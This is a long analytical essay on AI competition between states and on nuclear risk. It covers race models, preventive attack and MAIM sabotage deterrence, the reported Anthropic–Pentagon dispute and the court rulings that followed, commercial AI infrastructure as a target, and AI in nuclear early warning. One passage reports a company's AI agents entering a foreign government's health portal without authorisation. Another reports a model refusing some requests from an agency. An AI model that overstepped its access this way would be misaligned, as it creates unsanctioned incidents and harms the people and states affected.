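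According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces the risk from an AI race. The exception is a very hostile race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier concluded that information makes a race more dangerous, which would be a reason for governments not to share more of it, but later work has largely reversed that conclusion.

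The warning about closely matched rivals has held up better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which such races are also especially dangerous. In the same model, investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals learn about a developer's progress only after a delay, because companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models only two identical racers but acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. It also assumes that both learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, whatever they spend on safety.

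The disaster in the 2013 model is an AI that goes wrong, which need not mean war. The reasoning applies to war if a hastily deployed military system could start or widen one, for example by mistaking an exercise for an attack. Armed forces deploy many systems over many years, so coming second is a smaller setback than in the model, and there is less reason to cut corners. But only the winner's safety matters in the model, whereas in military competition the loser's faulty system can start a war as easily as the winner's.

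### Preventive attack

A state might launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, even if it sees no sign that its rival is about to attack. This differs from the first strikes in the section on crisis stability, where each side feared an immediate attack.

Suppose A and B are again disputing something worth 1, and B is ahead in AI. A's chance of winning a war is p1 now and will be p2 later. War costs A an amount c, and d is the weight A puts on the future, between 0 and 1. A fights now if

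p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c).

The left side is what A expects from fighting now, and the right side is the best peaceful deal that B could offer. B could give A everything for now, which is worth 1 − d. Later, A could get only the value of its threat to fight, which is p2 − c, or nothing if fighting would cost more than A expected to win.

With the illustrative figures p1 = 0.6, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.5 to A. If A expects its chance of winning to fall to p2 = 0.3, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so A fights. If p2 = 0.55, peace is worth 0.505, so A doesn't fight. A fights whenever p2 is below about 0.544, so when c is small, even a small expected decline can lead A to fight.

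If war costs c = 0.6, as a nuclear war might, fighting is worth 0 to A and peace is worth at least 0.1. A then has no motive to fight, however far it expects to fall behind. A could lose much more in a real nuclear war than the disputed stakes are worth, so 0.6 is a low figure.

In this example, A attacks even though both sides know each other's strength. B would like to promise A a better deal later, but A has no reason to believe a much stronger B would keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If B could credibly guarantee A 45% of the stake in future, peace would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505 to A, and A would not fight even with p2 = 0.3.

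Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could guarantee that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI enabled it to. They call this strategy restraint. A public promise might not be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and a later president might have different aims. But there is a precedent for restraint. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. A rival would also need less reassurance if it doubted that AI would give the United States overwhelming power.

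In practice, p2 is a belief about the future, so A may attack because it expects B's AI to be decisive, even if that expectation is wrong. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's research also ties the odds of preventive attack to leaders' beliefs about AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself. Informing leaders about powerful AI could therefore raise the risk of war, because a leader who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction has no reason to start a war over it.

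Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely, including that an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop research that appears harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast. A dispute over AI could also worsen an existing one. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would give both sides more reason to fight over the island.

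The formula also assumes that the worst outcome of peace is losing whatever is in dispute. A government might expect something worse, such as its own overthrow. If the worst outcome is worth −0.2 instead of 0, for example, with p2 = 0.3 and c = 0.6 as before, peace is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08. This is less than the 0 A expects from fighting, so A attacks. The motive disappears again if the cost of war is much higher, say 10. Whether leaders would start a nuclear war over AI therefore depends on whether they fear defeat by AI as much as nuclear war itself.

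Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end, and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would make such a war more or less likely. Nobody has an established way to turn these conditions into a probability.

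### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence on its own, its rivals would attack the project, which they could do through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. Every state would expect this response and so would not try to build superintelligence alone.

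In the formula, sabotage is attractive because c, the attacker's loss, is small. A state that would never accept c = 0.6 might accept c = 0.1. But if sabotage has a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear war with a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.595. With the other figures unchanged, the state no longer has a motive for sabotage. So a threat of sabotage is credible only if the attacker thinks escalation is very unlikely.

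A government would have to know how far a rival's project had got, which is very hard to detect. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This may be too pessimistic about espionage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and the state could presumably learn a lot about a model by stealing it. But it still wouldn't know what the next model will be able to do.

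There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, because AI capabilities improve gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear test. If one state thinks its rival has crossed the line and the rival disagrees, the rival will see the attack as unprovoked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that didn't expect sabotage would not be deterred, and might retaliate if sabotaged.

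Escalation seems to me the most serious problem for the proposal's stability.

The RAND essay argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage. If AI projects became better at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to attack them. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

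Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond to concerns about escalation by arguing that a state would try covert sabotage and cyberattacks long before it used missiles. They also argue that sabotage costs less and is less likely to fail than alternatives such as spending huge sums on a race. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". This is a reason to prefer deterrence to trust, but a government can't use it to decide when to attack. Patell and Guest object that the argument leaves out the possibility of building trust through restraint.

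Even if Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked, it might not last. Better algorithms and chips would gradually reduce the need for large data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think MAIM deserves study, because delaying AI development would give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe. They can't say whether MAIM would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than a race.

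### The case for racing and the case against it

The argument for racing is that someone could soon build AGI, and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, a democracy should build AGI before an authoritarian rival, which is either racing already or soon will be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone to improve safety becomes less secure.

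Supporters also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They add that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument but still conclude that racing is against a state's own interests. They model the disagreement as a game between two states and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one state's payoffs.

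| Outcome for the state | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a race because it would increase several risks, including preventive war and nuclear instability. These risks would remain even if states learned to control AGI, since a government could fully control its AI and still frighten its rival into attacking. A race would also leave less time for negotiation and make safety tests less useful, because a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains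 little from learning that its system is dangerous.

A decisive lead in AI may be hard to get, which would make racing alone less valuable. Rivals can steal models, copy their behaviour or sabotage the leader, and a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. States could also agree on safety rules and check that others were following them, which would make mutual restraint more valuable.

In the last column, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If q is the chance that the rival does so, holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is just an illustration.

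The increase from 3 to 5 is the least secure step, because it assumes that verification and enforcement can work. The paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement. It also takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, arguing that no government can be certain of this and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. That is a good argument against starting a race, but a weaker one against continuing one.

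In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends less on the rival's choice. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This could make falling behind less frightening, although a rival might see some of these preparations as a threat.

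### How much of the race is real

American officials describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and the current National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future". In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, according to AI Frontiers.

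Statements like these are easy to make, and the people who make them may want funding, votes or, in the case of companies, lighter regulation. Policies that require a government to sacrifice something are better evidence. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that both governments had adopted policies to get ahead in advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, at a cost to American companies. The restrictions show that rivalry shapes policy, but not that Washington is racing to AGI, because a government might restrict the same chips just to keep them out of Chinese weapons.

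There is also good evidence of military competition. The Chinese armed forces have spent a decade on what they call "intelligentization", which includes drone swarms and networks that combine data from many units to find targets. American forces used AI to analyse targets in the 2026 war with Iran. But in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputed that there is an arms race in spending, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. That figure leaves out private companies, which provide most of the money behind advanced AI.

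The evidence for a race to AGI between the two governments is weaker. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no such race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and developers published many of their best models. They cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no evidence in China's public statements or investments that it was racing to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still held that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Because two of them wrote the 2025 paper, this is not independent confirmation. A secret programme would also be hard to detect.

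Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, because AI has many civilian uses. They prefer "technology race", which can include an arms race in military AI. That term fits the evidence better than "race to AGI" does.

Even so, a country targeted by a policy with limited aims can see it as part of a race. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. China could see chip controls the same way. It can't easily tell whether the United States wants to keep certain chips out of weapons or to keep China permanently behind, and if it assumes the worse motive, it has a stronger reason to race.

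## How dependence on AI companies changes what states can do

Private companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI models, so a government that wants them for its armed forces usually has to buy them. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worried mainly that large technology firms could resist regulation and distort political decisions. Facebook and Google had recently fought Australia over payments for news. Governments were also negotiating a global minimum tax, partly because multinationals could legally avoid so much national tax. In both cases, states were trying to control companies from the outside.

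By 2026 the US armed forces were also customers of AI companies, so the companies can affect war in ways the 2022 paper did not cover. A supplier can withhold its product, and agencies that rely on the same model can all make the same mistake. An opponent can attack the supplier's data centres and satellites. The supplier's software can also cause an international incident that no government intended.

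### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is an American company that makes the language model Claude. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic and the department later disagreed over what the military could use Claude for. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

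The relationship was good for a long time. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

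In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave largely practical reasons for limiting the military's use of Claude. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would contradict its values. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but he wanted exceptions for broad areas of use (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). He also offered to help the Pentagon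 move to another supplier.

The department held that the law should limit what the military does, and that a company should not add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might interfere. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to it.

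The dispute came to a head in February 2026:

- On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
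- On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though the department itself could keep using Claude for up to six months.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

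Lin thought this behaviour was inconsistent. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a threat. She also found it hard to see why Michael would pursue a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable risk.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted against Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures while her case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to do the same in the other case, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital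 AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings went in opposite directions. The table draws on Lin's order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
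|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
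| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The courts disagreed less about the supply chain risk than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, but held that § 4713 did not require one. The majority counted Anthropic's training Claude not to do certain tasks as manipulating the product, and held that this was enough. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

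The courts disagreed directly about retaliation. Lin pointed to government statements that attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric. The D.C. Circuit thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term, because the department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company spoke publicly about AI safety.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided as of 20 November, so Anthropic's exclusion from defence work remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case.

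On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that the company prohibits battlefield management and weapons development. These prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account, and the interview does not explain the difference.

### What a supplier can withhold in a crisis

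The evidence suggests that Anthropic could not switch off a military system that uses Claude in the middle of a war, a possibility Michael raised in March. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. It also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government later said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, though such tests could miss a well-hidden flaw.

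A model's training can also limit what it does, whoever controls the computer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Similar refusals in a military operation could be more serious, but testing should reveal most of them before deployment.

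A company that runs a service itself has more immediate power. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite internet service, to extend coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused because, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson, he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. A company that offered AI only through its own data centres could withhold it just as quickly.

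The Starlink case has the clearest documented link to nuclear risk, because Elon Musk, a businessman, made a military decision based on his own estimate of that risk. It is much less clear whether his decision reduced the risk. Ukraine later attacked Russia's fleet in Crimea with naval drones and Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which suggests that Musk overestimated the danger, although one outcome is not enough to be sure. He also had less intelligence about Russia than the US government did, and voters could not remove him if he was wrong.

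In the Anthropic dispute, the government, not the company, halted use of the AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, prohibited the use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The pause shows that commercial models were used in work funded by an agency responsible for nuclear weapons, but not that Claude had any part in commanding those weapons.

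Trump and Hegseth also acted at a bad time, on the eve of the war with Iran. Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude in that war even after the talks collapsed. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera, American forces had reportedly also used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If these second-hand reports are right, the department was preparing to remove software that its forces were using in combat.

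This could affect nuclear risk if the department rushed a replacement into use before analysts knew its weaknesses. The new model might then produce a wrong assessment of an opponent's intentions, and a leader might act on it before anyone noticed the error. Nobody has documented such a sequence. It would also require the model's assessments to reach senior leaders and the military to lack other sources that could correct them.

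### When many agencies use the same model

Lin's order also shows how widely Anthropic's models had spread through the federal government. More than a dozen federal bodies, including the departments of State, the Treasury and Homeland Security, took steps to cut them off. If several agencies ask the same model about the same crisis, they may give a leader advice that seems independent but all comes from that model.

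Suppose three agencies each assess whether an opponent is preparing an attack. Each detects a real attack 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. Before seeing the assessments, the leader puts the chance of an attack at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A warning is 19 times as likely if the attack is real (95% divided by 5%), so three independent warnings multiply the odds by 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 and raise the chance of an attack to about 99%.

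If all three agencies simply repeated the output of the same model, the second and third warnings would add no information. A leader should then multiply the odds by 19 only once, which gives about a 16% chance of an attack. A leader who believed the agencies had worked independently would be almost certain of an attack that was unlikely.

The figures are invented, and real agencies would rarely be so dependent on one model. They have different sources and analysts, and may use a model only to sort or summarise what they collect. But even then, if the model leaves the same important message out of three summaries, three careful analysts can reach the same wrong conclusion.

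The court record shows shared reliance on Claude but no shared error in a military crisis, so the link to nuclear war is an inference. Using several suppliers would reduce the risk of shared errors, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many to choose from. The benefit would be smaller if their models were trained on similar data and made similar mistakes. Excluding a supplier for reasons unrelated to its model's accuracy leaves the department with fewer models to check against one another.

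### Data centres and satellites as targets

Commercial infrastructure becomes a target when armed forces depend on it. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that belonged to the American company Viasat and was used by Ukrainian forces. The attack also cut the remote connections to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom later blamed Russia.

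In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The law of war gives this threat some basis, because a civilian object can lose its protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker must still avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, which is difficult if the satellite or data centre also serves hospitals and banks.

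AI gives an opponent more reason to attack data centres. The computers that ran American targeting software in the war with Iran, for example, were militarily useful whoever owned them. An opponent targeted with such software has an incentive to destroy the computers running it, or to disable their power and cooling. It may not know which building runs the software, and might attack several to be sure.

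The link to nuclear war depends on whether nuclear forces use the same infrastructure. Strategists call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so that an attack on one also affects the other. If a commercial satellite carries both drone video and messages to a nuclear base, an attacker who disables it only to stop the drones could appear to be isolating the base before a nuclear strike.

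Neither the Viasat attack nor Russia's later attempts to jam Starlink led to nuclear escalation, but both happened in a war against a country without nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in the United States would hit a nuclear-armed state's own territory, and Washington could respond much more strongly, even if the attacker saw the building as a military supply depot.

### When a company's agents cross a border

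In all these cases a person decided to refuse a service, exclude a supplier or attack a network. AI agents can create an international incident without such a decision. In the Australian Medicare portal case, disclosed in September 2026, a company's AI agents entered a system belonging to the country's public health insurance scheme without orders from any state.

A health insurance portal has no military function, so an intrusion there gives a government little reason to fear an attack, but it is still a diplomatic problem. Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for a private company's actions unless it directs or controls the company. But a foreign government may not know whether the state did so, particularly if the company also works for that state's armed forces.

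If AI agents from an American company entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, China might initially think it equally likely that Washington had ordered the intrusion and that the company had lost control of its software. An innocent company would certainly deny acting on orders, but a company helping the government probably would too. If the chance of a denial from a company helping the government is 90%, the denial lowers China's estimate of the probability that Washington was responsible only from 50% to about 47%.

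Evidence that is hard to fake would help much more. Suppose the company could always produce convincing records of an accident, while a government that had ordered the intrusion could fake such records only 10% of the time. Seeing the records would lower China's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was ordered from 50% to about 9%. But the company might need days to find out what its agents had done. The records could also reveal how its models work, which would make both the company and Washington reluctant to share them with a rival.

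The same intrusion would be less alarming in calmer times. If China started with an estimate of 10%, it would have good reason to ask questions before responding. States have broken into one another's networks for decades without going to war, so even a deliberate intrusion would not normally start a war. The danger is greatest if the network carries warnings or orders for nuclear forces, because the victim might then fear that an attack was about to begin. The US and China could use the AI incident channel they announced in September to explain an intrusion, but the explanation could still be false or hard to check.

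The Medicare case shows only that a company's agents can enter a foreign government's system without state orders. The escalation between rivals is hypothetical. Still, a company could accidentally provoke a conflict between two states, a possibility that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not discuss.

### Who restrains whom

The strongest reply to these concerns is that states still make the rules, but few governments have as much power over the leading AI companies as the US government does. It threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its product, excluded the company from defence work and won in the D.C. Circuit. According to National Law Review, the ruling could extend to ordinary commercial features. For example, a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay could now count as a supply chain risk. Other countries that buy American AI can cancel their contracts, but they cannot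 use the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply them.

Even pressure from Washington did not make Anthropic give in. The company could afford to refuse because most of its customers are outside the military. It feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The government also still wanted its products. In April, a month after the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

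Companies can also restrain governments, which may reduce the risk of war. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and Anthropic's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons could have prevented a serious mistake. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If other suppliers reach the same conclusion, they may keep quiet about what their systems cannot do.

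In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues the opposing case that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious objection to giving suppliers a veto, because a commander cannot plan around software that may not carry out an order, and voters have no say in a company's values. But the department could still require suppliers to report what their models do badly without giving them any control over its operations.

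The White House tried a cooperative approach in the same month as the D.C. Circuit's ruling. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

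The accord is more relevant to runaway agents than to the other dangers discussed here, since better internal controls could stop agents from leaving a company's systems. Controls and audits would do much less about shared errors or attacks on data centres. The accord also did not settle the argument over who decides how the military uses AI, and in November Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk. The companies have commercial reasons to follow the accord while customers and regulators are watching, but those reasons weaken if a competitor gains by ignoring it.

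An outside auditor might also help in a crisis by confirming that an intrusion was an accident, but Beijing would have little reason to trust one working under an agreement between American companies and the American president.

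## AI in nuclear early warning and launch decisions

A president who hears that missiles are on their way sees almost none of the evidence directly. Satellites and radars collect it, computers turn it into missile tracks, officers judge what the tracks mean, and advisers summarise the result, all within minutes. AI could affect each of these steps. Early mistakes are especially dangerous because everyone later in the process may build on them.

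### From the sensor to the launch order

The American system is the best documented. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs the country's nuclear forces. In 2025 Admiral Richard Correll, now its commander, described the division of responsibilities in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Space Command manages the sensors, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) warns of attack, and STRATCOM is responsible for assessing missile threats and for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

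Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results. Several projects would expand AI's role. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. It is unclear how much of this software runs in the live warning system.

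Detecting a launch is easier than working out what it means. The launch could be a missile test, a satellite launch or an attack on another country, so officers have to combine the sensor data with intelligence about the opponent. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to build AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.

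*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors and commanders across the US armed forces. AI is central to the plan's "make sense" stage, in which software sorts and analyses incoming data to help commanders decide faster. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into this network. An AI system built for conventional war could then shape what nuclear commanders see, even if nobody had set out to put AI into nuclear warning. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon find a way to measure the plan's progress, so even officials may not know how far it has advanced.

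If the warning looks serious, officers call the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders into a conference. There is no public evidence that AI takes part, but the people on the call depend on briefings and may not know which parts came from a language model.

The president then chooses from options that planners prepared long before the crisis. Correll told the committee that a recommendation to use strategic forces would probably take into account the president's objectives, the readiness of the forces, the consequences of using them or holding back, and the country's vital interests. AI could estimate some of these consequences quickly or draw up new options during the crisis. A president might welcome the extra options, but nobody would have had months to check them for mistakes. Whether STRATCOM uses AI for this kind of planning is secret.

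To order a nuclear launch, the president proves his identity with a code, and the military sends a short encrypted message to the crews, who verify it before they launch. Machines transmit the message, but people give the order and carry it out. AI is more likely to help by keeping communications working and secure from hackers than by changing the decision.

### How much AI is in the system now

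Commanders of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) have been enthusiastic about AI. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that General Anthony Cotton expected it to bring strategic advantages to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), provided that a person stayed involved. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Cotton's successor, Correll, has described integrating AI as part of the current modernisation. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll says that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for tasks including sensing, planning and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wants to preserve human judgement.

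Speeches like these describe aims, and a commander overseeing an expensive modernisation has reason to sound ambitious. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a more modest assessment in War on the Rocks in 2026. They say that nuclear integration is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including on the cybersecurity of NC3.

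AI software outside NC3 can still affect nuclear decisions, because intelligence analysis informs them. For example, an analyst who uses AI to study Russian troop movements may influence how NORAD interprets a Russian launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) similarly warns that AI used for intelligence, targeting and decision support could affect how leaders interpret warnings and judge an opponent's intentions.

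Much less is known about other countries. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese armed forces, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is not automating launch decisions, but a military is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects.

### How much an alarm proves

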